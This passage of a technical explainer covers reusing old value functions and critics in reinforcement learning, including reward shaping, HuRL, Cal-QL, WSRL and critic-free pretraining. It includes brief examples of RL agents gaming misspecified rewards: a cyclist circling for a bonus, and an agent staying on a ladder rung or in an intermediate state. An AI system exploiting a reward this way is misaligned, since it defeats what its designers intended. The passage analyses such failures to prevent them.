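Another way to handle a changing policy is to describe it to the critic. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) use a critic that reasons in writing before it gives a score. Its prompt includes the actor's size and recent average reward, much as a gamma-net takes gamma as an input. This information improved training throughout their tests. Making ordinary critics larger helped little, as their errors were similar from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and varied sharply between random seeds.

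### When a warmed-up critic still causes failure

Warm-up does not protect the critic from problems later in training. Zhou and colleagues gave every method in their comparison the same 30-step warm-up, then trained on coding, mathematics and search tasks. Each of the older methods collapsed on at least one task. In one of these runs, explained variance approached 1 only after the policy had collapsed, so high explained variance doesn't always mean training is going well.

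One cause of failure was how training handled answers that ran past the length limit. Developers often drop these from training because the reward for an unfinished answer is unreliable. When Zhou and colleagues dropped them from both the actor's and the critic's updates, the average reward of the finished answers rose, but nearly all answers eventually ran past the limit.

The proof that a baseline is harmless averages over every action the policy might take. Once the developer drops some of them, the baseline's effects no longer cancel. Suppose half of all answers finish, with an average reward of 0.6, and the rest receive 0. If the actor learns only from finished answers, its tendency to finish depends on the baseline:

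| Baseline | Average advantage of a finished answer | Effect on the tendency to finish |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3, the average over all answers | 0.3 | Increases |
| 0.6, the average over finished answers | 0 | None |
| 0.9, an old critic's overestimate | −0.3 | Decreases |

Zhou and colleagues therefore dropped the overlong answers only from the actor's updates, so that the critic learned the average over all answers. This helped on the coding task, but two of three runs still collapsed. They also gave less weight to prompts with highly variable rewards when training the critic, and split its data into smaller batches to limit the effect of outliers. With all three changes, none of three runs collapsed.

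## Old value functions built into the reward

A developer can also freeze the old value function and add it to the reward. Whether the frozen values have a lasting effect on behavior depends mainly on the discount factor in the added reward.

### A bonus that cancels out

Extra rewards can speed up learning, but they can also teach the wrong behavior. In one well-known case, a simulated cyclist earned a bonus for moving closer to its goal and learned to ride in circles, collecting the bonus on every lap. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this. The developer gives each state a number, its potential Φ(s), and adds this amount to the reward for moving from s to s′:

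γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains the potential of each state it enters and loses it when it leaves. Over a whole run, the discounted bonuses add up to −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. Every policy's return changes by the same amount, so the best policy doesn't change. Ng and colleagues also prove that no other form of bonus guarantees this in every environment.

The cancellation requires the potential to be zero wherever an episode ends. Müller and Kudenko (2025) point out in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the agent otherwise keeps the potential of the last state, which can change the best policy.

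An old value function is an obvious choice of potential because it already estimates how good each state is. Wiewiora proved that a Q-learning agent with such a bonus behaves exactly like one without it whose initial Q-values have the potential added. The proof compares two agents that go through the same experiences. The shaped agent starts with Q-values Q₀(s, a) and receives the bonus, while the initialized agent starts with Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s) and receives only the ordinary reward.

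Suppose that, up to some point, both agents have changed each of their entries by the same amount, ΔQ. The shaped agent's next error is

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max [Q₀(s′, a′) + ΔQ(s′, a′)] − Q₀(s, a) − ΔQ(s, a)

For the initialized agent, the potentials come from the Q-values instead of the reward:

r + γ max [Q₀(s′, a′) + Φ(s′) + ΔQ(s′, a′)] − Q₀(s, a) − Φ(s) − ΔQ(s, a)

Φ(s′) is the same for every action a′, so it can move outside the maximum, and the two errors are equal. The next update therefore changes both tables by the same amount, as does every later one. The tables always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for all actions in a state. Greedy, epsilon-greedy and Boltzmann agents choose actions based only on the differences between their values, so both agents choose actions with the same probabilities.

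A frozen value function used this way stays in the reward forever, but its influence on behavior fades as fast as a warm start's. It also has the same weakness when starting values are too low. Müller and Kudenko trained agents to cross a 25-by-25 grid, with the optimal value function as the potential. Agents whose Q-values started at 0 learned quickly, but those that started at 1 or −1 had not converged after 100,000 steps. By Wiewiora's result, the agents that started at 1 were in effect starting 1 above the correct value everywhere, so they had to try every action, while those that started at −1 were in effect starting 1 below it and settled on poor actions.

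The starting outputs of a neural network are hard to set, so Müller and Kudenko add a constant to the potential instead. With a gamma of 0.9, raising every potential by 10 lowers the reward on each step by 1, except on steps that end the episode. The change has the same effect as starting all Q-values 10 higher.

Wiewiora's result requires the agent to store its values in a table, because updating a network's value for one state also changes its values for others. The potential must also stay fixed during training. If it changes, the best policy stays the same, but no set of starting values reproduces the agent's learning.

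The potential must also depend on the state alone, but an inherited Q-function gives different values to different actions. *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan, 2003) extends the method to potentials that depend on both state and action. The bonus becomes γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a), and the agent adds Φ(s, a) back to its learned values when it chooses an action. Without that correction, the largest deductions would fall on the actions that the old agent rated highest.

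Finally, the bonus must use the discount factor (gamma) of the agent being trained. This is easy to get wrong when the old values come from an agent with a different horizon.

### When the bonus uses the old discount factor

In the earlier example with gains, A gives a reward of 1 now and B gives a reward of 1 on every later step. At the old gamma of 0.9, the state after B has a value of 10, the state after A has a value of 0, and the state where the agent chooses between them has a value of 9. The new gamma is again 0.

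| Reward for the new agent | A | B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 1 | 0 | A |
| With a bonus at the new gamma of 0 | 1 − 9 = −8 | 0 − 9 = −9 | A |
| With a bonus at the old gamma of 0.9 | 1 + 0 − 9 = −8 | 0 + 9 − 9 = 0 | B |

With a gamma of 0 in the bonus, the next state's potential drops out. What remains is a deduction of 9 from both options, which can't affect the choice between them. With the old gamma, the agent maximizes

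r + old gamma × V_old(s′)

which is 1 for A and 0.9 × 10 = 9 for B. If V_old was accurate, this is the far-sighted Q-value from the earlier training. The new agent looks only one step ahead, yet it chooses exactly as a far-sighted agent would.

More training doesn't change the agent's preference for B. An agent that had only inherited a Q-value of 9 for B would switch to A after 21 tries, but when the old value function is built into the reward, every try of B confirms the 9. More exploration doesn't change the preference either, because the agent already rates both options correctly for the reward it receives.

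Far-sighted behavior can continue even after the developer removes the bonus. A greedy agent with the values in the last row of the table keeps choosing B. B gives a reward of 0, which matches its learned value, so the agent never tries A and never learns that A is now worth 1 instead of −8. If the bonus had left out the term −V_old(s), the agent would have learned values of 1 for A and 9 for B, and would switch to A after trying B 21 more times. The term doesn't affect the agent's choice while the bonus is in place, but it determines whether the learned values are too low or too high once the bonus is gone.

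At a new gamma between 0 and the old one, part of the bonus cancels as usual. The part that doesn't cancel is worth

(old gamma − new gamma) × V_old(s′)

on every step. It replaces the future value that the agent loses by using a lower gamma.

### Shortening the horizon on purpose

Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, add this leftover term deliberately. Their method, HuRL, gives the agent an easier short-horizon task and uses an existing estimate of long-term value, the heuristic h, to make up for the missing future. A setting λ between 0 and 1 divides the work. (It is unrelated to the λ in generalized advantage estimation.) The agent trains with

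reward: r + (1 − λ)γh(s′)

discount factor: λγ

This is the original task when λ is 1 and a contextual bandit when λ is 0. In a contextual bandit, the agent observes a state and picks the action with the best immediate reward. Episodes still have their original length, so the agent has to learn good choices in every state it reaches.

In the example with gains, a λ of 0.5 lowers gamma from 0.9 to 0.45. B then earns a bonus of 0.45 × 10 = 4.5, and the agent's own estimate of the next state adds another 4.5. The total is still 9, and would be at any λ because h is exactly right, so λ only changes how much of the total the agent has to learn for itself.

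An inaccurate h has different effects, which Cheng and colleagues illustrate with a row of ten states. The agent starts in state 3, and the episode's outcome is decided at either end. Going left soon brings a reward of 0.1. Going right brings a penalty of 0.2 first and a reward only later, but it is the better direction at a gamma of 0.9. With a λ of 0.5 and no heuristic, the agent goes left.

They then tried two heuristics: the value function of this short-sighted policy, measured at a gamma of 0.9, and the value function of a policy that moves at random. From the starting state, random movement earns even less than the short-sighted policy, yet its value function was the better heuristic. It rises and falls along the row in the same way as the optimal values, so the agent found the best policy with a λ of 0.5 or less. With the short-sighted policy's values, the agent failed at a λ of 0.5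 and was certain to succeed only as λ approached 1.

The usefulness of an old value function depends on whether it ranks states in a useful order. An agent trained on a short horizon may have learned a ranking that works badly over a long one, so a competent old agent can leave a worse value function than an incompetent one.

Cheng and colleagues prove that the return a policy loses, compared with the best policy for the original task, is the sum of two parts:

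loss = regret + bias

Regret measures how far the policy falls short of the best one for the reshaped task. It tends to be smaller when λ is low, because a short-horizon task takes less experience to solve. Bias comes from training on the reshaped task instead of the original, and it grows if h is poor and λ is low. Adding the same number to every value of h changes neither regret nor bias.

If h is within ε of the optimal values after the best such shift, the bias is at most

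ε × (1 − λγ)² / (1 − γ)²

With γ = 0.9, this limit is 100ε at λ = 0 and 2.1ε at λ = 0.95. These are worst cases. A more detailed bound separates underestimates, which matter along the path of the best policy because they make good states look unattractive, from overestimates, which matter in the states the agent visits.

This reverses the advice for starting values. Inherited Q-values that are too high correct themselves, but a frozen value that is too high attracts the agent indefinitely. Cheng and colleagues therefore recommend pessimistic heuristics, and in particular "improvable" ones, for which some action in every state satisfies

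r + γh(s′) ≥ h(s)

on average. An agent can then always find an action at least as good as h predicts. The true value function of any policy has this property, even if the policy is poor. So do the values that some cautious offline algorithms learn from a fixed dataset.

### What HuRL gained in simulated robot tasks

Cheng and colleagues tested HuRL with SAC on four simulated robots, using 30 random seeds for each final comparison. For the heuristic, they trained a network to predict the returns in data collected from partly trained SAC agents. All the main agents also started with a policy that imitated the actions in that data, so the comparison isolates the effect of the heuristic.

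With the heuristic, agents learned much faster on the one-legged hopper and the humanoid. The gain was minor on the cheetah, and the method may have converged to a worse solution on the swimmer. Shortening the horizon by lowering gamma in the same way, but without a heuristic, brought no improvement.

Ordinary potential-based shaping with the same values made SAC perform worse than no shaping. Cheng and colleagues suggest this is because shaping changes the scale of the values, to which SAC is sensitive, and because it leaves the agent with the same long horizon to learn over.

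HuRL normally raises λ toward 1 during training, which gradually removes the old values from the reward, along with any bias they introduce. On the hopper, however, the best schedule kept λ almost constant at 0.95, so the best agents relied on the frozen values throughout training. If the original gamma were 0.99, this λ would cut the effective horizon from 100 steps to 17. Performance dropped when λ was raised above 0.98, which supports the paper's view that the shorter horizon caused the faster learning.

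### Looking a fixed number of steps ahead

A developer can also cut the horizon after k steps instead of lowering gamma. Sun, Bagnell and Boots (2018), in *Truncated Horizon Policy Search*, add a potential-based bonus and then train the agent to maximize the total over only the next k steps. Most of the potentials cancel, leaving

k steps of real rewards + γᵏV_old(state after k steps) − V_old(s)

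The last term is the same for every action, so the agent acts on real rewards for k steps and on the old values for everything after that. Ng had already reached a similar result for the discount factor, gamma, in his 2003 thesis. According to Sun and colleagues, he found that a potential close to the optimal values lets a developer lower gamma without losing much performance.

If V_old is exactly the optimal value function, k can be 1. Otherwise, setting k to 1 can fail badly, as Sun and colleagues show with an example that amounts to a road with two lanes. The agent picks a lane before each step. One lane is free and the other costs 1 per step, so the correct future cost is 0 in the free lane and 1 in the other. Suppose the old function predicts 0.51 and 0.49 instead. Each estimate is off by only 0.51, but their order is wrong, so an agent that looks one step ahead takes the costly lane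 every time. With a gamma of 0.9, its total cost is 9 instead of 0. It would choose correctly if it also counted the real cost of the lane it is about to enter.

If the old values are off by ε, an agent that looks one step ahead can lose an amount proportional to ε × γ / (1 − γ). If it looks k steps ahead, the loss is at most proportional to ε × γᵏ / (1 − γᵏ). At γ = 0.99, the factor multiplying ε falls from 99 for one step to 9.5 for ten steps and 0.58 for a hundred.

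Sun and colleagues tested this on simulated control tasks with 25 random seeds. They trained an expert, recorded its behavior, learned a value function from the recordings and discarded the expert. On the four tasks with continuous actions, agents needed a k of about 20 to 30 percent of the full horizon to do well. With a k of 1 they learned very little, probably because the recordings covered only a small part of the possible states.

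In Sun and colleagues' experiments, shaping over the full horizon beat the same algorithm without shaping. Cheng and colleagues found the opposite, but they used SAC. Sun and colleagues used TRPO, a policy-gradient method that may be less sensitive to the scale of the values.

Old data can also mislead when the person or program that produced it knew something the new agent can't observe. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) describes a robot learning to walk. The demonstrators knew what step size would keep the robot balanced at each moment, but the data doesn't record this.

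| Source of the values | Robot unstable | Robot stable | Shaping bonus for becoming stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct values | 5.0 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| Data from a competent demonstrator | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Data from an incompetent demonstrator | −23 | −42 | −19 |

With the incompetent demonstrator's data, the robot would receive a penalty of 19 for becoming stable. If the agent optimizes reward over the full horizon, the shaping terms cancel out and the penalty only slows learning, but an agent with a short horizon would keep avoiding stability.

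Li and colleagues replace these estimates with upper bounds. For actions the demonstrator didn't take, they assume the best possible reward and the best possible next state, and if they have several datasets, they use the lowest bound for each state. Their potentials are therefore optimistic, while Cheng and colleagues recommend pessimistic ones. The two recommendations are compatible because the methods treat the horizon differently. Li and colleagues' agent keeps its full horizon, so the potential works like an optimistic starting value that experience corrects, whereas HuRL shortens the horizon, and experience doesn't correct h while λ is below 1.

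### Robots guided by a simulator's values

The clearest practical case comes from robots that first learn in simulation. In *Rapidly Adapting Policies to the Real World via Simulation-Guided Fine-Tuning*, Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2025) took a policy and value function trained in a simulator and continued training on a real robot arm. They froze the simulator's value function, V_sim, and used it as Sun and colleagues did, with a horizon of one or four steps.

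The one-step version used SAC. Yin and colleagues marked every training segment as finished after one step, so SAC could not bootstrap from its own critic. Its target was therefore

r + γV_sim(s′) − V_sim(s)

This is the case in the last row of the table for A and B, with a real robot. Its training objective covered one step, and everything it learned about later steps came from the simulator.

The tasks were hammering in a nail, inserting a table leg into a hole, and pushing a puck, a towel and a soft ball to the edge of a table. Policies transferred directly from the simulator did badly because it modeled contact and friction poorly and represented the towel and the ball as pucks. Within an hour of fine-tuning with the frozen values, the robot succeeded every time at hammering and pushing. Within two hours, it succeeded at insertion 70 percent of the time.

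Ordinary fine-tuning from the same simulated training was slower and less successful, and performance often dropped sharply during training. Yin and colleagues link this drop to the forgetting that Wołczyk and colleagues studied. A frozen value function gives some protection because training can't erase it. Shaping without the shorter horizon also did worse, so both shaping and the shorter horizon seem necessary, as in the HuRL experiments.

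A one-step horizon should be risky according to Sun and colleagues' analysis, because V_sim was learned in a simulator with the wrong physics. Yin and colleagues use a pendulum to explain why it works. If the real pendulum has friction that the simulator lacks, the motor can apply extra torque to cancel it, and the real pendulum then moves exactly as the simulated one did. Different actions produce the same motions, so a path along which V_sim rises in the simulator also exists in reality. V_sim is therefore improvable in Cheng and colleagues' sense.

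Yin and colleagues prove that if V_sim is improvable and the horizon of H steps is short enough, the loss from errors in V_sim is at most proportional to ε × γᴴ. When γ is 0.99 and H is 1, the factor multiplying ε is 0.99 instead of 99. The assumption that V_sim is improvable is plausible for pushing and hammering, but it would fail if the simulator allowed a motion that the real robot can't make. The precision a task requires also matters. In tests that transferred agents between simulators, the choice of H barely affected a walking task but had a large effect on a task that required putting a peg in a hole.

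### Counting the future twice

In all these methods, the weight on the old value function and the agent's own gamma add up to the old gamma. In HuRL, for example, the weight is (1 − λ)γ and the agent's gamma is λγ, which add up to γ. If the sum were larger, the agent would count some of the future twice.

Suppose a developer adds 0.9 × V_old(s′) to the reward in the example with gains but leaves the agent's gamma at 0.9. Each step after B now gives a reward of 1 + 9 = 10, so the state after B has a value of 100, and B has a value of 9 + 90 = 99 instead of 9. The agent is now rewarded just for reaching a promising state, and it adds up those rewards over a long horizon.

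Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show that this can produce the worst possible behavior. They call the error conflation of reward and value. In their definition, a reward function conflates the two if it equals

(1 − β) × true reward + β × optimal value

for some β above 0, apart from a change of scale or an added constant. Their agent maximizes its average reward per step, which amounts to an unlimited horizon.

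The example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, where the reward is 0 and the probability of leaving on each step is small. When it leaves, it enters an intermediate state, where the reward is −1. From there it can move to the goal, which gives a large reward and returns it to the common state, or it can stay and receive −1 on every step.

Suppose the agent leaves the common state with probability 0.01 per step and the goal gives a reward of 100. A full round takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or 0.97 per step. Suppose also that the developer's reward function mistakenly gives 5 in the intermediate state, because being there is a sign of progress. Going round then earns the agent about 1.03 per step, while staying in the intermediate state earns 5, so the agent stays. Its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest average any policy can get.

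With these numbers, even a small error, such as a β of 0.03, makes the agent stay in the intermediate state. That state's value is about 97 higher than the common state's, so 3 percent of the difference outweighs the penalty of 1, and the agent can collect the bonus on every step.

Marklund and colleagues expect problems when an agent can rarely return to high-reward states but can easily stay in states that merely lead to them. They cite an earlier experiment in which an agent played Montezuma's Revenge and trained on a reward function learned from human feedback. The agent had to get past a ladder and collect a key to finish the level. The learned function rewarded climbing, so the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

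In that experiment, the value function entered the reward by accident. People comparing short clips of behavior tend to prefer the one that ends in a more promising position, and standard methods treat this preference as a sign of higher immediate reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people judge single steps this way, and the comparisons link all the states, the learned reward is the optimal value function plus a constant.

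The term −V(s) in potential-based shaping prevents the problem. An agent that stays in the intermediate state would gain and lose that state's potential on every step, leaving only the true reward of −1. If the potential is the optimal value function, the shaped reward is the optimal advantage, and maximizing it over any horizon leaves the best policy unchanged. This guarantee holds only for the exact advantage. Marklund and colleagues cite experiments in which agents did poorly when they maximized a learned approximation.

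## Offline pre-training followed by online fine-tuning

Training a robot by trial and error is slow and can be dangerous, so developers often start from recorded data. They pre-train an actor and a critic on a fixed dataset, then let the agent act and continue training on the new experience. The reward and the discount factor, gamma, stay the same, and only the data change. Any problems the inherited critic causes must therefore come from the dataset or from how the critic learned from it.

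### Why offline critics give values that are too low

In offline training, the target r + γQ(s′, a′) uses an action a′ that the policy prefers in the next state, but the recorded data may not contain that action. If the critic overrates it, the overestimate spreads to earlier states. The agent can't discover the error by trying the action, as an online agent would.

Conservative Q-learning, or CQL, deals with this by making the critic pessimistic. It adds a penalty to the critic's usual loss:

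α × (average Q of the policy's actions − average Q of the actions in the data)

To reduce the penalty, training lowers the values of actions the policy would choose and raises the values of actions in the data, with α controlling how strongly. These effects partly cancel for actions that are common in the data, but the values of actions missing from it are only lowered. The policy therefore stays close to actions the data supports, but the values can end up far below any return the agent could get.

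In *Cal-QL*, Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023) found that this error in scale hurts the agent when fine-tuning begins. They tested four offline methods on a simulated pick-and-place task with a distracting second object. All four started fine-tuning at about half the maximum score. Three then improved slowly, but CQL's score dropped at once and took many steps to return to its starting level. During this recalibration phase, CQL's average Q-value rose sharply, and the score recovered as the values reached their true range.

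Suppose that in some state, a good action in the data is worth 10 and a mediocre action missing from the data is worth 4. Each time the agent tries an action, its estimate of that action's value becomes exactly right.

| | Good old action | Mediocre new action | Greedy choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 10 | 4 | Old |
| CQL, before fine-tuning | 2 | 1 | Old |
| CQL, after one try of the new action | 2 | 4 | New |
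| Cal-QL, before fine-tuning | 6 | 5 | Old |
| Cal-QL, after one try of the new action | 6 | 4 | Old |

With CQL's values, the agent abandons the better action after a single exploratory try of a worse one, and its estimate of the better action then stays at 2. As with other pessimistic starting values, the agent keeps the better action only if it happens to try that one first.

Nakamoto and colleagues' remedy, Cal-QL, limits this pessimism with a one-line code change. In the first half of CQL's penalty, it replaces Q(s, a) with the larger of Q(s, a) and V_ref(s), the value of a reference policy in that state. Lowering an action's value below V_ref(s) then no longer reduces the penalty. The reference policy is the one that produced the dataset, so its value is easy to estimate without bootstrapping, from the rewards recorded after each state.

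The last two rows of the table use a floor of 5. The new action now starts above its true value, so trying it lowers the estimate and the agent keeps the good action. But the agent would still switch from an action worth 10 to a new one worth 7, because the floor only prevents switches to actions worse than the reference policy. A poor dataset also gives a low floor, and with neural networks, Cal-QL can't enforce the floor in every state. Even so, Nakamoto and colleagues report that Cal-QL beat the best earlier methods on 9 of 11 tasks.

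### What happens when the offline data are gone

Cal-QL, like most methods of its kind, continues to train on the offline data during fine-tuning, which takes a lot of computation when the dataset is large. Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, found that it also slows later learning, so they examined what goes wrong without the data. In their Kitchen tasks, a simulated robot arm has to complete four household jobs. Without the offline data, CQL's success rate fell to almost zero and never recovered. The same happened to IQL, an offline method that avoids evaluating actions missing from the data. Cal-QL's success rate also fell, then recovered but barely rose above its pre-trained level.

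They then varied the share of offline data in each training batch from 25 percent to zero. The critic's errors on the agent's new experience stayed small at every setting, but its errors on the offline data grew as the share fell, and its average Q-value on that data diverged.

The critic also came to underestimate the agent's new actions, in what Zhou and colleagues call a downward spiral. Suppose a reward of 1 lies about ten steps ahead and gamma is 0.99, so the correct value is about 0.9. The policy strays into a slightly unfamiliar state, where the critic's estimate is only 0.1 because of conservative pre-training. The target for the step before is then 0.99 × 0.1, and a nearly correct estimate of 0.9 starts to fall toward 0.1. That lower estimate then reduces the targets for earlier steps. If the agent is still training with CQL or Cal-QL, the penalty also keeps lowering the values of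 actions the agent hasn't tried.

The inherited values made the CQL and IQL agents lose their pre-trained behavior, and the agents couldn't regain it even after the values recovered.

Zhou and colleagues' method, Warm Start Reinforcement Learning or WSRL, avoids the spiral in three steps:

1. Load the pre-trained actor and critic, and discard the offline data.
2. Let the frozen actor act for 5,000 steps. Store the transitions, but update nothing.
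3. Train both networks with ordinary SAC, without any pessimism, making four updates per step in the environment.

The third step uses ten critics and layer normalization for stability. The pre-training can use any offline method, and most of the experiments used Cal-QL.

The 5,000 warm-up steps help because the frozen actor visits states and takes actions like those in the offline data, where the critic is least pessimistic. This makes the first targets reasonable, and frequent updates can then recalibrate the critic quickly. Filling the buffer with random actions gave hardly any benefit over starting with an empty one, so the warm-up does more than keep the networks from overfitting to a few transitions. Filling it with the same number of transitions from the offline dataset also worked less well than collecting new ones with the frozen actor. A warm-up of 1,000 steps sometimes left training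 unstable, while 20,000 steps slowed improvement on one of the Kitchen tasks.

WSRL's performance still dropped when training began, but it recovered much faster than the other methods. Zhou and colleagues also tried training only the critic for the first 10,000 or 30,000 steps, much as developers do with language models, but performance dropped as soon as the actor began to learn. Some of the drop may be unavoidable, since a tiny change in the actions can turn success into failure in a task with an all-or-nothing reward.

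Over the first 50,000 steps of fine-tuning, WSRL's policy hardly changed in the states the agent visited. It changed more in the states of the offline dataset, many of which no longer mattered. In a maze, for example, the dataset covers nearly every corridor, but fine-tuning rewards reaching only one goal. The critic also stayed close to its starting point. The comparison used probabilities computed from each state's Q-values, which removes any shift common to all actions. It therefore shows that the critic largely kept the relative values of actions, but not whether the Q-values themselves stayed the same.

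### What the actor and the critic each contribute

Zhou and colleagues also ran WSRL with either the actor or the critic starting from random weights. Without the pre-trained actor, learning in Kitchen was much slower. The pre-trained critic clearly sped up learning in Antmaze, where a simulated four-legged robot must find its way through a maze and is rewarded only at the goal, but it brought no additional benefit in some other tasks. They suggest that pre-training produced a better critic in Antmaze because the datasets there cover far more of the possible states and actions than the Kitchen data or the demonstrations for Adroit, a simulated five-fingered hand.

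Results from a rival method, JSRL, indirectly support reusing the critic. JSRL lets the pre-trained actor begin each episode but discards the pre-trained critic. A version that also started from the pre-trained actor's weights did as well as WSRL on the Adroit tasks but significantly worse in Antmaze and Kitchen. The two methods differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than removing the pre-trained critic from WSRL.

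WSRL also worked on a real robot, which had to insert a plastic block with pegs into matching holes using two cameras on its wrist. The offline data were about 17,000 transitions of mixed quality from an earlier training run. The robot succeeded in 13 of 20 trials after pre-training with Cal-QL, and in all 20 after 18 minutes of WSRL. Those 18 minutes included 11 minutes of collecting warm-up data and seven of training.

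For comparison, a system called SERL started with random networks but had the same recordings in its replay buffer. After 50 minutes it had failed all 20 of its trials, and it often stopped moving in positions that the recordings didn't cover. Pre-training clearly helped, but the result doesn't show how much the critic contributed, because WSRL started with both pre-trained networks and SERL with neither.

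### The case for leaving the critic behind

In *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?* (July 2026), Dong, Polonsky and colleagues directly tested what pre-training the critic contributes. They used six simulated manipulation tasks, such as placing a can in a bin, stacking cubes and solving a button puzzle. They trained an actor by imitation on 10 to 100 demonstrations, then fine-tuned it twice, once with a critic pre-trained on the offline data and once with a randomly initialized one.

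The fine-tuning algorithm, EXPO, relies heavily on the critic. The imitation policy proposes several actions, a small second policy slightly adjusts a copy of each, and the agent takes whichever candidate the critic rates highest. Yet pre-training the critic made little or no difference, and in several tasks it slowed learning. Where it helped early, the advantage later disappeared.

Dong and colleagues argue that the pre-trained critic evaluates the wrong policy. It estimates how well the imitation policy will do from each state, while fine-tuning needs the values of the better policy that the agent will eventually learn. To test this, they trained an imitation policy that succeeded almost every time and pre-trained its critic until the values settled. They then measured how often that critic rated the actions of a fully trained reinforcement learning agent higher than those of the imitation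 policy. The result was close to that for the trained agent's own critics, but not the same. They also tried three ways of improving the critic offline by having it evaluate actions with higher values than the imitation policy's, but none helped.

This mismatch can't be the whole explanation, because a random critic is also wrong about the final policy, usually by more, yet it did just as well. Another of their findings explains more. Actions sampled from a single imitation policy are nearly identical in any given state, so a critic trained on them learns values that barely differ between actions. Those values can separate promising states from hopeless ones but are little help in choosing among EXPO's candidate actions.

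Initialization via Policy Ensemble (IPE) gives the critic more varied actions to learn from. The developer trains several extra policies on the same demonstrations, lets each one act in the environment and puts all the results in the replay buffer. On average, IPE performed 1.26 times as well as fine-tuning with an ordinary pre-trained critic. Performance generally rose with the number of policies and was best with five extra ones, even though the total number of attempts stayed the same. With no extra policies, IPE is an ordinary warm-up like WSRL's.

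A month later, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) went further in *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* and left the critic out of the main pre-training. The actor learns by imitation for a million updates. A new critic then trains on the offline data, usually for only 10,000 updates, before the agent starts to act. The method therefore shortens the critic's offline training about 100-fold but doesn't remove it. Without this short phase, fine-tuning could become unstable.

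They applied the method to several existing algorithms and tested it on 25 tasks from OGBench, a collection of robot benchmarks, and three from Robomimic, which uses human demonstrations. The algorithms all train a flow policy to imitate the data. This is a generative network that can represent several good actions for the same state. FQL also trains a second, faster actor to choose actions the critic rates highly while staying close to the flow policy. QC samples sequences of five actions from the flow policy and uses the critic to choose among them. QCFQL combines the two. The table gives final success rates for four of the cases with larger differences, two in each direction.

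| Task and algorithm | Critic from full pre-training | New critic |
|---|---|---|
| Three cubes, task 4, QCFQL | 30.8% | 98.4% |
| Button puzzle, task 2, FQL | 12.8% | 62.0% |
| Four cubes, task 4, QC | 89.6% | 71.6% |
| Square peg (Robomimic), FQL | 23.2% | 12.4% |

Across all the tasks, large gains were more common than large losses, especially on tasks with three cubes. On Robomimic, the two approaches usually performed about equally well. The two approaches also start fine-tuning with different actors, because the critic helps to train the actor in ordinary pre-training. On one task with two cubes, for example, FQL began fine-tuning with a success rate of 49 percent after ordinary pre-training and 13 percent after pre-training without a critic, though both versions reached 100 percent.

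Li and colleagues attribute the gains to inherited pessimism. Their algorithms have no penalty like CQL's, but the offline data contain many failed or clumsy attempts, and bootstrapping spreads the low returns from these attempts through the values. In a test that supports this explanation, the actor only imitated the data during the critic's short training phase, and lengthening that phase lowered both the critic's average value and the agent's final performance.

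They also built a toy problem with 16 states, a bad exit worth −8 and a good exit worth 12. The offline policy nearly always heads for the bad exit and the online policy for the good one. A critic trained first on the offline policy had larger errors throughout fine-tuning than one that started from random weights. This is probably because some moves are worth nearly 12 if the online policy takes over afterward, but about −8 if the offline policy does. The pretrained critic's estimates for these moves start off wrong by about 20, while those of a new critic, which start near zero, are wrong by only about 12.

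An old value is a better starting point than zero only if it is closer to the new value. In the toy problem it often isn't, because Li and colleagues designed the two policies to have opposite goals. The example proves that an inherited critic can be worse than none, but not that this is common.

The sign of the rewards also matters. In OGBench, rewards are negative until the robot finishes the task. At −1 per step and a gamma of 0.99, a state is worth −100 under an old policy that never finishes from there, but about −39 under a policy that finishes in 50 steps. A new critic that starts near zero is closer to −39 than the old critic's −100 is, and its error is optimistic, so experience can correct it. This may be one reason new critics did well on these tasks, although the 10,000 offline updates remove part of that optimism before the agent acts.

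### Reshaping the critic before handing it over

Instead of discarding the critic, a developer can train it to suit the algorithm that will use it next. de Lara and Shkurti (2026), in *SMAC*, do this for SAC, whose actor follows the slope of the Q-function. At the optimum of SAC's objective, the critic and the policy satisfy

∇ₐ log π(a|s) = ∇ₐ Q(s, a) / α

Here α is the weight of SAC's reward for randomness, not of CQL's penalty. The equation means that the Q-value increases in the direction in which actions become more probable. SMAC builds this property into the critic during pre-training. A separate network learns this direction from the dataset, with an emphasis on attempts that earned high returns. Training then penalizes the critic if its slope points in a different direction. For actions missing from the data, the Q-values therefore increase toward familiar actions, which gives the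 actor a direction to follow as well as lower values for unfamiliar actions.

Agents pre-trained with SMAC showed no drop in performance at the start of fine-tuning on any of six standard robot tasks, whether they were fine-tuned with SAC or with TD3, a related algorithm. When fine-tuned with SAC, agents pre-trained with IQL showed a drop on four of the six tasks, and those pre-trained with TD3+BC, which adds an imitation penalty to the actor, showed one on five. On four of the tasks, SMAC's total shortfall in reward during fine-tuning was 34 to 58 percent smaller than the best competitor's.

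De Lara and Shkurti explain the usual drop in performance geometrically. They took an agent's weights before and after fine-tuning and tested agents with weights on the straight line between them. In tasks where performance dropped during fine-tuning, these intermediate agents also did badly, as if a valley separated the two good solutions. With SMAC, performance rose steadily along the line. These results fit their explanation but don't prove it, because training doesn't follow a straight line through the weights.

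Another of their experiments complicates the idea that WSRL's critic helped in Antmaze because it was trained on broad data. They generated increasingly large datasets with a policy that succeeded 70 percent of the time. Even when there was enough data to learn an optimal policy offline, ordinary pre-trained agents quickly lost that policy during fine-tuning. More data can make a critic more accurate but still leave it with gradients that worsen the policy when SAC follows them.

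SMAC's offline phase takes about three times as long as IQL's, and it performs worse with a more common optimizer. de Lara and Shkurti compare SMAC mainly with other pre-trained critics, so their results show that the form of an inherited critic matters, but not that inheriting one is better than starting from scratch.

### Protecting the actor instead

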